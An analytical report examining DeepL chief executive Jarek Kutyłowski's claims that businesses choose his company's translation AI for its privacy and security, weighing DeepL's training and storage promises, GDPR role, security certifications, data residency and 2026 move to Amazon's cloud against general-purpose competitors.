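# Jarek Kutyłowski on data security, privacy and enterprise trust in language AI

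## Kutyłowski's argument that businesses choose AI they can trust

Jarek (Jarosław) Kutyłowski is the founder and chief executive of DeepL, a company in Cologne that sells AI for translating and improving text and, since 2024, for translating speech. He argues that businesses need more privacy and security than they get from general-purpose AI, meaning models that do many tasks, such as those of OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. In its publicity, DeepL goes further and presents its German base and European law as reasons to prefer it to foreign suppliers.

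Kutyłowski comes from Poland and moved to Germany in the sixth grade, as he told Chowdhry in *DeepL* (2025), an interview for the business site Pulse 2.0. He has a doctorate in computer science with an emphasis on mathematics, according to re:publica's *#rp25 Speaker Jarowslaw Kutylowski* (2025), a speaker profile from a Berlin conference on digital society. In 2016 he led the team at Linguee, an online dictionary, that built a translator. The company launched the translator in August 2017 and renamed itself DeepL, and Kutyłowski became chief executive in 2019.

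Anyone can use the basic translator for free. The paid subscriptions, DeepL Pro, have more features and stronger promises about the customer's text, including a promise not to train AI models on it. DeepL says in *Secure and compliant Language AI for business communication* that it has over 200,000 business customers. In *DeepL founder Jarek Kutyłowski on how to have an edge in AI* (2024), Lewin asked who the customers were, and Kutyłowski named law firms, technical companies, financial institutions and governments.

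### Who answers for a text under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU law on handling personal data, meaning any information about an identified or identifiable living person. It has applied since May 2018 and assigns duties by role.

Suppose a machine maker in Stuttgart uses DeepL Pro to translate a supply contract into Polish. The contract contains personal data: the names, signatures and telephone numbers of the people who negotiated it. The machine maker is the "controller" because it decides why and how to use the data, and DeepL is a processor because it translates on the machine maker's instructions. Article 28 of the GDPR requires the two to have a processing agreement, and DeepL's *Privacy Policy* gives an address for arranging one. If DeepL handles the contract on another company's servers, that company is a sub-processor. Amazon became one in 2026.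 The machine maker must have authorised the use of sub-processors, at least in general terms, and DeepL remains liable to the machine maker if they fail to meet their obligations.

Much of the contract falls outside the GDPR because the price, the delivery dates and the design of a gearbox are not personal data. To protect these, the machine maker relies on its agreement with DeepL and on trade secret law. Businesses that want a text kept confidential usually want all of it protected, so a supplier's compliance with the GDPR gives them only part of what they want.

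### The steps of the argument

Kutyłowski gives the pieces of his argument in separate interviews. Put in order, and with one premise supplied that the others need, they run as follows:

1. Businesses gain most from language AI on important texts, and many of these are confidential (a fact to check).
2. The more powerful AI becomes, the more its users have to trust it (a judgement, and partly a forecast).
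3. Many AI tools share the text that users enter or train on it (a fact to check, supplier by supplier).
4. General-purpose models cannot give businesses the privacy and security that such work needs (a judgement, though it depends on facts about each supplier).
5. DeepL can, and businesses will choose it for that reason (a fact about DeepL's safeguards joined to a judgement about buyers).

It is plausible that businesses use DeepL on important texts. In the New York Stock Exchange's *DeepL CEO Jarek Kutylowski on AI Breaking Language Barriers* (2026), Kutyłowski described uses ranging from casual emails to a customer's most important research documents and legal papers. In *Why Specialized AI Models Are Challenging the Frontier Labs* (2026), a podcast conversation sponsored by DeepL, he gave Kantrowitz a similar scale, from spam emails up to regulated documents such as the leaflets that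 come with medicines. Important texts are not always secret. A mistake in a medicine leaflet could injure a patient and expose the manufacturer to a lawsuit, but every patient gets a copy. An argument about privacy has to rest on texts that need both accuracy and secrecy, such as research papers and draft contracts.

Kutyłowski's fullest remarks on trust come from the conference talk recorded in re:publica's *DeepL Dive* (2025). The English version is a machine transcript of a live interpretation, so it is a guide to his meaning rather than his exact words. He argued that trust will matter more as AI grows more powerful, because people will use it for more valuable things. He contrasted someone who has an email translated and checks it before sending with someone who signs a translated contract without checking it and then works from it. A month later, in Atomico's *Coffee with DeepL’s Jarek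 Kutylowski* (2025), an interview by one of DeepL's investors, he said that people still supervise most AI but will have to trust it more as it does more on its own over the coming years.

Both remarks concern trust in a system's reliability, meaning whether its output is right and it does what its user wants. The privacy argument concerns a different kind of trust, in confidentiality. How well a system translates does not determine whether it deletes a contract at once or stores it and passes it on, so the growing power of AI does not by itself give a business more reason to worry about confidentiality. Kutyłowski could link the two, though, with an example from his own company. In November 2025 DeepL launched DeepL Agent, software that carries out office tasks. He told Johnson in *Why DeepL wouldn’t settle for “good enough” AI* (2025) that it could take over manual work in finance, legal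 and personnel departments. A supplier whose software works inside those departments handles far more confidential material than one that receives a single document for translation.

Kutyłowski's argument depends on a comparison with general-purpose AI. He told Chowdhry that general models cannot offer the "data privacy and security" that businesses expect of AI translation, or the accuracy and customisation. He then gave three examples of harm: a badly translated email, an insensitive reply from a chatbot, and a law firm that misreads a client's contract. All three are failures of quality rather than data leaks, and he did not say what general-purpose AI providers do with their customers' text that makes them unsuitable.

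With Kantrowitz he was much more specific about the other advantages of a specialised model. He said a model that does many things has to divide its parameters (the numbers it learns in training) among them, so it translates less well than if it had been trained for translation alone. He added that a smaller model runs faster on the same hardware and costs less. These are technical reasons why breadth might reduce accuracy and speed, but there is no such reason why breadth would weaken privacy. Whether a supplier stores a text, trains on it or sends it abroad depends on how the supplier has built its service and what it has agreed with the customer. A general-purpose AI provider can promise a paying business not to train on its text, and a specialised company can refuse to make that promise. The claim that general models "can" not offer enough privacy is therefore too strong if read literally.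 It may still be true of particular services, or of the free chatbots that employees use without asking anyone, but checking that requires comparing the terms.

His best reason for thinking that DeepL does better is its focus on translation for businesses, which he told Lewin gives it "a slightly smaller playground" in which it can "obsess about security". That is plausible, but a much larger company can also afford a much larger security department. He could add that DeepL builds its own models and so does not need to send customers' text to another AI company for translation, but he usually discusses those models to explain their quality, speed and cost. As evidence of DeepL's safeguards, he pointed Chowdhry to encryption, GDPR compliance and two security standards, ISO 27001 and SOC 2, which he called vital for customers in law and finance.

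It is harder to establish whether businesses choose on these grounds. Kutyłowski told Atomico that "the most regulated industries", including healthcare and banking, trust DeepL, and that this is one of its big advantages. But a bank might have picked DeepL for the quality of its translations. Leprince-Ringuet and Sraders (2026), in *‘Europe is a digital colony’*, quote two people from the industry who disagree about what customers want. Pierre-Carl Langlais, a cofounder of the French AI company Pleias, reports that customers favour local AI to protect personal data and company secrets, especially in regulated sectors. Benjamin Erhardt, a venture investor in Munich, thinks that a competitive product comes first and sovereignty, meaning independence from foreign suppliers, is a bonus. Neither gives figures, and Langlais sells the kind of product he says customers prefer. Both could be right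 if businesses first rule out the suppliers they distrust and then buy the best product from those left.

Kutyłowski's own sales pitch would fit that reading. He mentioned security when Lewin and Chowdhry asked him how DeepL stands out. When a German television presenter asked why DeepL's AI was better, in Börse im Ersten's *Jaroslaw Kutylowski (DeepL) im Interview über Künstliche Intelligenz (KI)* (2025), he talked about research, an early start and knowing how customers use translation, but not security. A year later he gave the New York Stock Exchange much the same answer, adding speed and cost. What a chief executive leaves out of a short broadcast is weak evidence, but privacy looks like a supporting argument in his case for DeepL, behind quality.

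### How far he makes the European claim

DeepL's publicity claims that European law itself makes the company the safer choice. Its *EU Data Protection Standards* describes the EU's data protection laws as "considered the strongest in the world" and offers customers "additional benefits" because the company is based in the EU. It also states that foreign authorities cannot obtain customers' texts or the translations. The document describes the GDPR as a future law and counts 28 EU member states, so it probably dates from about 2018, long before DeepL took on Amazon as a sub-processor. DeepL's blog also quotes Axel von dem Bussche, a partner at the law firm Taylor Wessing, who calls the European base "really an advantage" for lawyers because it spares them the usual difficulties with subcontractors and with transfers of data out of the EU.

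Kutyłowski himself is more reserved. At re:publica, the interviewer, Katharina Meyer, brought up digital sovereignty, compliance with the GDPR and EU regulation, and said that DeepL's publicity mentions them. He talked about trust in general and did not discuss the law. But her question ended with trust in AI and culture's role in it, so he may have been answering only the last part.

Kutyłowski told Atomico that Europeans have a "mindset of thinking a little bit further when it comes to trust" and to the consequences of technology, and he offered DeepL as an example of what one can build on it. He was describing a habit of mind, which a company outside Europe could share, and he did not mention data protection law. He told Johnson that customers in European markets recognise DeepL as a European company and that this helps it win them. He did not say why, and he immediately warned that a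 technology company has to aim at global markets.

Kutyłowski does not say outright in any of these interviews that European data protection law gives DeepL a competitive edge. He comes closest when he mentions the GDPR to Chowdhry while explaining what distinguishes DeepL from its competitors. But he listed it as a standard that DeepL meets, alongside two that are not specifically European. American companies that offer services to people in the EU also have to comply with the GDPR, so compliance alone cannot set a European supplier apart.

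In 2026 Kutyłowski spoke about European independence more often, mostly for economic reasons. In April, after customers criticised the move to Amazon's cloud, he did assure a press event that data would stay within DeepL's "sovereign environment", as Leprince-Ringuet and Sraders report. By October he was focusing on the economic case. Constantin (2026), in *Mistral and DeepL CEOs push back on Europe quitting frontier AI*, cites a Politico interview in which he argued that Europe needs its own models and "the whole value chain of AI". He said software companies now spend on AI models part of what they once spent on engineers' salaries, and without European models that money goes to the United States. This argument does not imply that a contract is less safe with an American supplier.

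### Selling on the GDPR and opposing the AI Act

re:publica advertised his talk as offering insights into "regulation as an opportunity". On stage at re:publica he was cooler about it. Europe's rules and bureaucracy do not stop anyone from building a company there, he said, with DeepL as his proof, but the more regulation a company faces, the more it will turn to markets where progress is easier. He told Atomico that regulation always hinders business in some way. His example was the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law that puts duties on the makers and users of AI systems according to the risk involved. By November 2025 he was blunter. "The easiest way would be not to have an AI Act" is the headline quotation in Table.Media's *The easiest way would be not to have an AI Act* (2025).

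One can value the GDPR and oppose the AI Act without contradiction, because the GDPR covers what happens to people's data and the AI Act covers what AI systems do and how risky they are. The general claim that regulation pushes companies towards other markets is harder to defend, because it must also apply to the GDPR, which DeepL advertises as a benefit.

Kutyłowski does not address this in those interviews, but his remarks to Atomico suggest an answer. He thought DeepL might be "really good at handling" compliance with the AI Act, but worried that the Act would make customers less willing to adopt AI, so that the market would grow more slowly than it does outside Europe. The GDPR, by contrast, gives customers a reason to pay for a careful supplier. The machine maker in Stuttgart already has duties towards the people named in its contract, and it needs a processor that helps it meet them.

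This is a respectable answer, but it relies on a prediction about buyers, and he gave no figures to support it. The GDPR also makes some businesses hesitate before sending text to an outside supplier, and the AI Act might reassure cautious customers once they know what it requires of them. He made a better defence at re:publica, where he said that customers and society demand trust and technology then has to provide it. If trust comes from demand and from how a company behaves, he can take privacy seriously and still want fewer laws. That defence fits his own statements, which seldom appeal to European law, better than it fits DeepL's advertising.

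## The promise not to train on paying customers' texts

DeepL's promise not to train its models on customers' text covers only DeepL Pro. The company does train on what people enter into the free translator.

Training worries businesses for two reasons. First, a supplier needs a text only while translating it, but to train on the text it has to keep it longer and process it for an unrelated purpose. Second, training teaches a model to predict text like its examples, and the model may learn some passages well enough to reproduce parts of them. In the worst case, a price from the Stuttgart machine maker's supply contract could appear in a competitor's translation. The chance is probably small for any single contract, but the machine maker could not measure it, and deleting the file afterwards would not undo the training.

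The GDPR also makes it legally difficult to train on customers' texts, because training a model for everyone would serve DeepL's own purposes and go beyond a processor's role. That is probably one reason the company bars personal data from the free translator.

### One contract in the free translator and in DeepL Pro

If an employee of the machine maker uploads the contract to the free translator, DeepL may, under its privacy policy of July 2026, process the document and its translation "for a limited period of time to train and improve" its neural networks. DeepL does not say how long this period is. It may also train on the employee's corrections to the translation. A revision in September did not change this passage, and ConductAtlas (2026), a website that tracks changes to company policies, lists only new details about payment data for the revision of 10 October.

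The employee would also be breaking the free service's terms of use, which forbid users to enter confidential or personal data and refer them to DeepL Pro for both (DeepL, 2024). Logging in with a free account makes no difference. The machine maker's paid subscription, if it has one, would not help either if the employee forgot to use it. DeepL's *Previous Terms & Conditions*, a set of business terms still online in November 2026, do not treat anything a customer sends to the free services as confidential information.

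According to DeepL's 2024 security page, *We take security seriously*, DeepL Pro held pasted text only in working memory. It wrote uploaded documents to disk while translating them, but in encrypted form. The key existed only on the subscriber's own system and in volatile memory, which loses its contents when the power goes off, so someone who stole the disk could not have read the documents.

DeepL gives a similar account in its 2026 *Security and data residency whitepaper*. The company says it does not store source texts or translations on disk "during standard operations", and that it encrypts documents twice, once individually and once as part of the storage device.

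As an exception, DeepL may automatically store a text for up to 72 hours to find the cause of certain faults that occur during translation. It encrypts the text, does not link it to a customer and deletes it afterwards. Selected employees can obtain the decryption key in individual cases with management's prior approval, and DeepL logs the process.

DeepL also keeps a record of each document translation for 14 days, on both the free and paid services. The record includes the file type, the languages, the number of characters and any errors. For the free translator, it also includes the content of any glossary the user applied.

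Among its paid products, DeepL offers one free plan, DeepL API Developer, which lets programmers connect their own software to DeepL through an interface called an API. Under the July 2026 version of DeepL's *Previous Terms & Conditions* for Pro customers in general, the company may store text sent through this plan "perpetually". If a programmer at the machine maker tests new software on the free plan with real contracts, those contracts could stay on DeepL's servers permanently.

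### No training, no storage and no access

A promise not to train on a text is different from a promise not to store it, and neither stops people from reading it. A supplier could train on a contract and then delete it, or store it for years without training on it. Even a supplier that did neither could let an engineer look at the text while fixing a fault.

DeepL has sometimes promised more in its publicity than in its contracts. In its *EU Data Protection Standards*, DeepL guaranteed Pro subscribers that "we never store the texts they translate". But under its business terms, DeepL does store text temporarily, as far as the service technically requires, and for up to 72 hours after certain errors. The difference is small for most businesses, but a law firm that has told its clients that no outside company ever stores their documents would need to know about it.

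Access is the hardest of the three to rule out. A model cannot translate text it cannot read, so DeepL's servers have to decrypt each request when it arrives and encrypt the result before sending it back. Encryption protects the contract from outsiders in transit and on disk, but not from DeepL during translation. Some customers use their own encryption keys (BYOK) to protect stored material such as glossaries and saved translations, but DeepL still has to decrypt a text to translate it.

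For that moment, the customer relies on DeepL's promise, in its business terms, not to look at customers' text unless it has to diagnose and solve technical problems that could interrupt the service. Outside auditors can check whether the company's controls enforce this rule. Whether an authority could order someone to hand over the text depends on who runs the servers and which country's law they operate under.

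### Text that customers ask DeepL to keep

Businesses often want a translation company to store some of their text, because doing so makes later translations more consistent. A glossary fixes how DeepL translates particular terms, so that a machine maker's "Getriebe" always becomes "gearbox". Saved translations let users return to earlier work. DeepL keeps both until the customer deletes them. In its privacy policy of September 2024, DeepL called saved translations "the only exception" to the deletion of Pro texts, although the next paragraph described stored glossaries as well.

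The exception has since grown. In a revision that ConductAtlas detected on 5 September 2026, DeepL added a section on three features that use stored text:

- A **translation memory** stores segments of a source text together with their translations, for reuse. The machine maker could keep every clause of its standard contract in German and Polish. DeepL stores the memory until the customer deletes the entries, the memory or the account.
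- **Translation Memory Generation** builds such a memory from a document and an existing translation. DeepL matches the corresponding segments and then deletes both files immediately. The matched segments stay in the memory, however, so much of the contract may remain on DeepL's servers after the files have gone.
- **Adaptive Translation** imitates the customer's terminology and style. DeepL stores reference documents and calculates "embeddings" from them, which are lists of numbers that represent passages of text. It uses these to find the stored passages closest to a new text and gives them to the model as context.

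Adaptive Translation differs from training because the model only uses the stored passages while it translates, and its parameters need not change. DeepL promises to use the passages and their embeddings only within the customer's account and not to train or improve its models with them. Under the policy, DeepL deletes the embeddings when a customer deletes the underlying text or the account. Customers can also switch the feature off at any time, but the policy does not mention deleting the embeddings when they do. Customers who want the embeddings deleted can delete the text as well.

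These features are compatible with a ban on training, and each customer can decide whether to use them. But they weaken the protection that quick deletion provides, because a thief or a court can only obtain text that still exists. A contract that DeepL would otherwise have deleted after translating it may now stay on its servers for years. If the machine maker ends its subscription, DeepL deletes the saved content 90 days later, and the machine maker cannot access it in the meantime. It would do better to export what it needs and delete the rest before leaving.

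### How the wording has changed

DeepL stated on its 2024 security page that Pro subscribers' texts "are not used to train our models". This wording allows no exceptions, even with the customer's permission. A 2024 copy of DeepL's *Keep your customer promises with industry-leading privacy and security* mentions consent only for storage: data is "never stored without consent, and never used to train" the company's own models.

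DeepL combined the two on a later security page, still online in November 2026, where it says texts are "never stored or used for model training without your consent". Under this wording, DeepL could train on a business's texts if the business agreed, but it does not explain there what counts as agreement. A separate form that a manager must sign would be a much better safeguard than a sentence in the standard terms.

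DeepL qualifies the promise differently on a support page from 2026, where it states that it does not use paying customers' data "for training models outside your account". Read literally, this would allow DeepL to train a model on the machine maker's contracts for that company's own use. No competitor would receive translations from that model, so the risk of a leak to other customers would largely disappear. But DeepL would still have to keep the contracts after translating them.

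The phrase may simply refer to customisation. In the business terms, "Customer Training Data" means glossaries, example documents and similar texts that a customer submits to improve its own translations. DeepL may use them only for that customer. Despite the name, the terms do not establish that DeepL trains a separate model for anyone.

None of this is good evidence that DeepL has started to train on paying customers' texts. When it announced its move to Amazon's cloud in 2026, DeepL repeated the promise without qualification. Its privacy policy has also been more consistent than its publicity. In September 2024, January 2026 and July 2026, DeepL told Pro customers that "your texts will not be used to improve the quality of our services". This wording is broader than a ban on training, since it also seems to rule out using a customer's contract to test a new model. The looser versions come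 from a sales page and a help page, and careless drafting could explain them.

The contract matters more than any of these pages because a customer can enforce it. Under the business terms, DeepL may use a customer's content "solely in order to provide DeepL's Services to Customer". The clause does not mention training, but training a model for all customers goes well beyond providing a service to one of them. DeepL could argue that better models are part of the service, though its privacy policy would make that difficult. A careful buyer would still ask for an explicit ban on training in the contract, and a definition of consent if DeepL wants an exception.

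### Whether the promise sets DeepL apart

Kutyłowski's claim that general models cannot give businesses enough privacy is true only if DeepL's competitors cannot offer similar terms. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, is a useful test case because businesses can get these general-purpose models in several ways, on different terms.

A European business that buys directly from Anthropic has little control over where its data is processed and stored. *EU-Region für Claude* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes the company's documentation as it stood in August 2026, when customers could have their text processed either in the United States or anywhere in the world, but could store data only in the United States. Restricting processing to the United States cost 1.1 times the standard price. DeepL had an advantage here because it offers data residency in Europe on some plans.

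The same business could keep its text in the EU through Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's cloud service for running AI models. According to Cornelißen, the business could let Amazon move requests between European locations or restrict them to one, such as Ireland or Stockholm. Frankfurt, the usual choice for German companies, had no Claude model of its own.

Since December 2026 Amazon has also offered Claude in the customer's own data centre. According to Cornelißen's *Claude on-premises* (2026), the customer provides space, power and cooling, while Amazon installs and runs the equipment. Amazon says that neither it nor the model suppliers will train on the customer's data, and that its hardware prevents even its own staff from reading the data. Cornelißen found no independent test of the hardware claim, and it is unclear how far American law applies to such an installation. The offer suits large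 organisations, but a medium-sized machine maker that wants to translate contracts is unlikely to build a data centre to do so.

The table compares where a business can have its text processed. It leaves out free and consumer products, which have terms of their own.

| Business product | Where processing can take place | What the customer needs |
|---|---|---|
| DeepL Pro | Any of DeepL's regions by default; Europe only with data residency | The Enterprise plan, or an add-on to certain other plans |
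| Claude directly from Anthropic (August 2026) | The United States only, or worldwide | A 10% surcharge for the United States only |
| Claude through Amazon Bedrock (August 2026) | Within the EU | EU routing, or a location such as Ireland or Stockholm |
| Claude on the customer's premises (December 2026) | The customer's own data centre | Space, power and cooling; Amazon publishes no price |

The differences between the three Claude products come from who runs the model, where, and on what terms. They cannot come from the model's breadth, because all three products offer general-purpose Claude models. The differences therefore count against Kutyłowski's claim.

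DeepL's terms could still be better than most, since location is only one part of the comparison and Anthropic is only one competitor. To establish a wider advantage, Kutyłowski would have to compare DeepL's promises on training and retention with the business terms of OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic, rather than the terms of their consumer chatbots.

The Register, a technology news site that Cornelißen quotes, calls a pledge not to store data "a promise rather than a technical barrier". The same is true of a pledge not to train on customers' texts, because the machine maker cannot see what goes into DeepL's next model, just as it could not see what went into a competitor's.

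DeepL's free translator is the clearest evidence that a company's specialisation does not protect users' texts. DeepL makes both the free translator and DeepL Pro, yet it trains on what users of the free version enter. This may even make it easier for DeepL to keep its promise to paying customers, since free users supply fresh text and corrections. A general-purpose AI provider with a popular free chatbot could make the same arrangement.

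Payment explains more, because paying moves a DeepL customer from terms that allow training to terms that do not. But payment does not bring every protection. A paying DeepL customer without data residency has no guarantee of European processing, and in August 2026 a business that paid Anthropic directly could not get that guarantee. Protection depends on the contract for the particular product, so a business has to check that its employees use that product.

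## What GDPR compliance and security certificates show

The machine maker in Stuttgart cannot look inside DeepL's servers, so it has to rely partly on checks by others. Kutyłowski named three credentials to Chowdhry: GDPR compliance, ISO 27001 and SOC 2. His company also cites C5, a German scheme for cloud services, and HIPAA, an American health privacy law. DeepL has listed the GDPR among its "security certifications", but the GDPR and HIPAA are laws, and a company can say it obeys them without anyone checking.

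| Credential | Who checks | What they check | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR compliance | Data protection authorities and courts, often after a complaint or a breach | Whether the company obeys the law on personal data | None fixed |
| HIPAA compliance | US authorities, often after a complaint or a breach | Whether the company obeys the law on health information | None fixed |
| ISO 27001 | A certification body, for DeepL TÜV Rheinland | The company's system for managing security | Up to three years, with yearly checks |
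| SOC 2 Type II | A certified public accountant | Whether the company's own controls worked | 12 months for DeepL |
| C5 Type 2 | An independent auditor | Whether the company met criteria set by a German federal office | At least six months |

### Two laws without certificates

DeepL is legally required to comply with the GDPR. The regulation provides for voluntary certification of particular kinds of processing, but DeepL names no such certificate. Its statement that it "fully align[s]" with EU data protection law is its own assessment. An authority can fine DeepL if that assessment is wrong, which gives the company good reason to be careful, but no authority approves a translation service in advance. The machine maker also has to form its own view, because Article 28 lets it use only processors that offer sufficient guarantees.

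HIPAA, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act, protects patients' medical information in the United States. DeepL announced in May 2025 that it complied with the law and presented itself as a partner to American healthcare providers and research institutions (DeepL, 2025). The US government does not issue HIPAA certificates, and DeepL's *Trust Center*, a collection of security documents, does not name anyone who assessed the company's compliance.

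A hospital in Ohio would require a supplier to accept HIPAA's duties by signing a contract called a business associate agreement. Anthropic also signs these agreements, though some of its newer products, such as its slide and document tools, were not yet available to customers with a HIPAA set-up. For a German machine maker that handles no American patient data, HIPAA compliance is at most a sign that DeepL can follow strict rules.

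### ISO 27001 for DeepL and for its data centres

ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. Under it, a company identifies its risks, chooses controls to reduce them, checks the results and corrects what fails. TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company, audited DeepL in November 2020. When DeepL (2021) announced the certificate, Kutyłowski said the company was now "officially able to help our customers meet their own compliance standards". This claim is modest and fair, since a bank, for example, often has to show its own auditors that its suppliers manage security properly.

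TÜV Rheinland's *Certificate* (2023) covers the "development, operation and distribution of in-house developed translation software". DeepL's controls are listed in a separate "statement of applicability", and the certificate does not distinguish DeepL Pro from the free translator. DeepL can therefore hold the certificate and still train on free users' texts. The standard covers how a company protects information, while law and contracts determine what the company may use it for.

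That certificate expired on 30 October 2025. DeepL reports that it passed a later audit against the 2022 version of the standard, and DeepL Agent has its own certification. A buyer should ask for the current certificate and check which products it covers.

DeepL has also cited certificates that belong to other companies. On its older security page, DeepL said it kept its servers in Finnish data centres whose operator was certified to ISO 27001. DeepL owned the servers, and the operator ran the buildings. The operator's certificate was a reason to trust the locks and the power supply, but not evidence of how DeepL's engineers handled decrypted text.

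The same distinction applies to Amazon, whose ISO, SOC and C5 credentials DeepL now counts among the benefits of using Amazon's cloud. According to AWS's *Cloud Computing Compliance Criteria Catalogue (C5)*, customers can use Amazon's C5 attestation to understand the controls Amazon has in place. DeepL could still make a mistake in the software it runs on Amazon's machines.

### SOC 2 and C5, which test controls over months

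The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants developed SOC 2. A company describes its controls, and an outside accountant examines them. For a Type I report, the accountant judges the design of the controls on a particular date. For a Type II report, the accountant also tests whether the controls worked over a period. If DeepL requires engineers to get management's approval before obtaining a decryption key, for example, the accountant might check whether a sample of requests from that period had been approved.

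What an audit report shows depends on which controls the company describes. Maximilian Ehrlich, DeepL's head of information security, says in DeepL's article on the audit that each report "reflects its own designed controls". Two suppliers can therefore both have a clean report even if one set itself much stricter rules.

The article presents SOC 2 as covering five areas: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. DeepL claims only security, availability and confidentiality on its security page. This isn't improper, because a company may choose which areas to add to security. But a buyer who read only the article could wrongly conclude that an accountant had examined DeepL against the privacy criteria.

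DeepL says that its audit report for October 2023 to September 2024 found "no deviations" from its security controls, and it renewed the report in 2025. This is good evidence that the company follows its own procedures. DeepL also says the audit "verified that we never store any DeepL Pro translation data". That cannot be literally true, because DeepL makes exceptions for faults and saved translations. Perhaps the accountant confirmed that DeepL deletes texts when its rules require it.

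DeepL provides the full report only on request, so the machine maker should ask for it and check whether the controls DeepL described include the ban on training. If they do not, the accountant had no reason to test the ban, and a clean report is no evidence that DeepL keeps that promise.

C5, the Cloud Computing Compliance Criteria Catalogue, is an audit scheme that lets an independent third party verify a cloud service's security (Ludwig, 2026, *BSI C5 Explained*). Germany's Federal Office for Information Security only writes the criteria, although DeepL calls the C5 Type 2 attestation it obtained in 2025 "recognition" from the office.

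DeepL says there are 114 criteria and that the test period is at least six months. Kiteworks, a security software company, counts 121 criteria in the 2020 edition. DeepL may have left out criteria that do not apply to its service, or used an older total.

C5 makes suppliers easier to compare than SOC 2 does because its criteria come from outside the company. A C5 Type 2 attestation has also been legally mandatory for cloud services in German healthcare since July 2025, according to the audit and advisory firm Rödl (2025).

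According to its 2026 white paper, DeepL maintains C5 compliance only "for specific in-scope services and regions", including Amazon's region in Stockholm. Without data residency, a customer's text may go to Amazon's regions in Oregon or Tokyo. A customer who needs C5 should therefore get DeepL to confirm in writing that its attestation covers the product they use and the region their text goes to.

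### The customer's own controls

Customers control some protections themselves. With single sign-on, employees log in to DeepL through their work account, so they lose access when their employer closes it. Customers can also decide whether DeepL's support staff may enter their account. DeepL keeps audit logs of significant account activity, such as failed logins and deleted accounts, for three months. To investigate a problem from before then, a company would need to have saved its own copy of the logs.

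Two further controls are aimed at employees who paste contracts into the free translator. On the larger plans, an administrator can require everyone on the company's network to log in before using DeepL, and can route anyone who signs up with a company email address into the company's account. Neither would stop an employee who uses a personal phone and a personal email address.

BYOK, or "bring your own key", is the most elaborate of these controls, and DeepL offers it to Enterprise customers. DeepL describes the set-up on a help page. For the machine maker it would work like this:

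1. The machine maker creates an encryption key in its own account with Amazon's cloud.
2. It gives DeepL permission to encrypt and decrypt with that key, and enters the key's address in its DeepL settings.
3. DeepL uses the key as the master key for the machine maker's glossaries and saved translations. The master key protects the other keys that encrypt the text itself.
4. If the machine maker withdraws the permission, DeepL can no longer decrypt the stored text once its temporary copies of the keys have expired.

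After the last step, the machine maker cannot read the text in DeepL either. DeepL compares this to a hotel guest who destroys the only key to a room. A customer who just wants to return to DeepL's own keys must ask DeepL to remove the customer's key before withdrawing the permission.

When DeepL announced its move to Amazon, it said that removing the key puts a customer's data "completely out of reach" of DeepL and its infrastructure partners. This is true of stored text, but DeepL can read a document while translating it, and removing the key later does not undo anything that happened to the text during translation. The help page lists only saved translations and glossaries, so customers who use the newer translation memories would need to ask whether BYOK covers them.

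American competitors offer much the same feature as DeepL's BYOK (bring your own key), which the company calls "one of the most advanced security innovations of any platform, anywhere". Grammarly's *Bring Your Own Key FAQ* describes customer keys, also held with Amazon, for encrypting stored data, and Microsoft offers customer keys for its language service.

### The University of Hamburg's rules for DeepL Pro

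The University of Hamburg bought DeepL's paid service but kept its confidential texts out of it. The university's computing centre opened DeepL Pro to staff on 13 February 2024 and noted in *DeepL Pro Nutzung freigegeben* (2024) that, unlike the free version, it does not store translated texts. DeepL had by then held an ISO 27001 certificate for more than three years, though C5 and HIPAA came later.

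The University of Hamburg's *Lizenzvereinbarung*, the licence agreement that staff had to sign, allowed website texts, instructions and published articles. It barred contracts and other confidential material, personnel files, job applications, interview transcripts, trade secrets, internal documents and unpublished patents. It also barred sensitive personal data, such as information about health, religion or political opinions. Staff had to anonymise texts or replace identifying details with pseudonyms before sending them, and take barred material to the university's own translation service.

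The machine maker's supply contract would have failed this test both as a contract and as an internal document. The university based its rules on the GDPR's principle of data minimisation, under which an organisation should handle no more personal data than it needs. A security certificate cannot show that a translator needs to see a job applicant's name, or release a university from a promise to a research partner to keep an agreement secret.

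These 2024 rules may no longer apply. In May 2026 the university announced a new contract with DeepL, negotiated jointly with other German universities. University of Hamburg's announcement, *Neues DeepL-Angebot an der UHH* (2026), describes the features but does not mention limits on content.

Other universities set different limits on what users could enter. The University of Kassel's *DeepL (machine translation)* permitted personal, confidential and internal information, such as internal contracts, in the university's centrally managed DeepL Pro accounts. Kassel ended its trial in June 2026 for financial reasons. In a notice about Amazon's involvement from 20 May 2026, the University of Göttingen's *Automatic translation service German/English* told users of the university's own DeepL-based tool not to enter sensitive or personal information.

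DeepL's contracts leave this decision to the buyer. In the *License Agreement for Software as a Service (SaaS)* that DeepL signed with Masaryk University in Brno in 2022, the customer agrees not to send any data if privacy law or a duty of confidentiality forbids it. If the customer misjudges this through its own fault and a third party sues, the customer must cover DeepL's costs.

### Why certificates still help a buyer

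Most businesses have no practical way to inspect a supplier themselves. DeepL's *DORA Addendum*, an explanation of its terms for financial companies, allows customers one audit a year, on site if necessary, though not of DeepL's sub-processors. A large bank might send a team to Cologne, but a machine maker with two people in its IT department would do better to read a report by someone who has already inspected DeepL.

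Certificates also help customers hold a supplier to account. DeepL has to describe its controls, and an auditor who finds that it ignored them will record the failure where customers can read it. This matters because compensation may be small. Under the Masaryk contract, DeepL's liability is unlimited for deliberate acts and gross negligence, but for slight negligence it is generally capped at twice what the customer pays in a year. A leaked supply contract could easily cost the machine maker more than that, so it has good reason to prefer a supplier whose failures are likely to become known early.

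However, DeepL's credentials set it apart from other suppliers less than its claim to comply with regulations "other AI solutions can't meet" suggests. Smartling (2025), a translation company in New York, obtained ISO 27001 certification five years after DeepL and also lists HIPAA, SOC 2 and the GDPR. C5 is more likely to decide a sale, at least in German healthcare, where cloud suppliers need it to meet the legal requirement.

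## The 2026 move to Amazon's cloud

Until 2026 DeepL translated paying customers' texts on its own servers in Europe, a selling point that American competitors could not easily copy. On its blog, DeepL told businesses that it alone controlled these servers and so kept full control of their data, "unlike in cloud-based environments". It avoided subcontractors where possible because they make it harder to see who handles the data, and it had recently stopped using an outside company to process PDF files. Axel von dem Bussche, the Taylor Wessing partner who praised DeepL's European base, listed the benefits as no transfer of data out of the EU or the European Economic Area, servers under DeepL's control, and "no subcontractors". His firm was a DeepL customer and the post was publicity, but data transfers, servers outside the supplier's control and subcontractors are real obstacles for a lawyer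 who has to approve a supplier.

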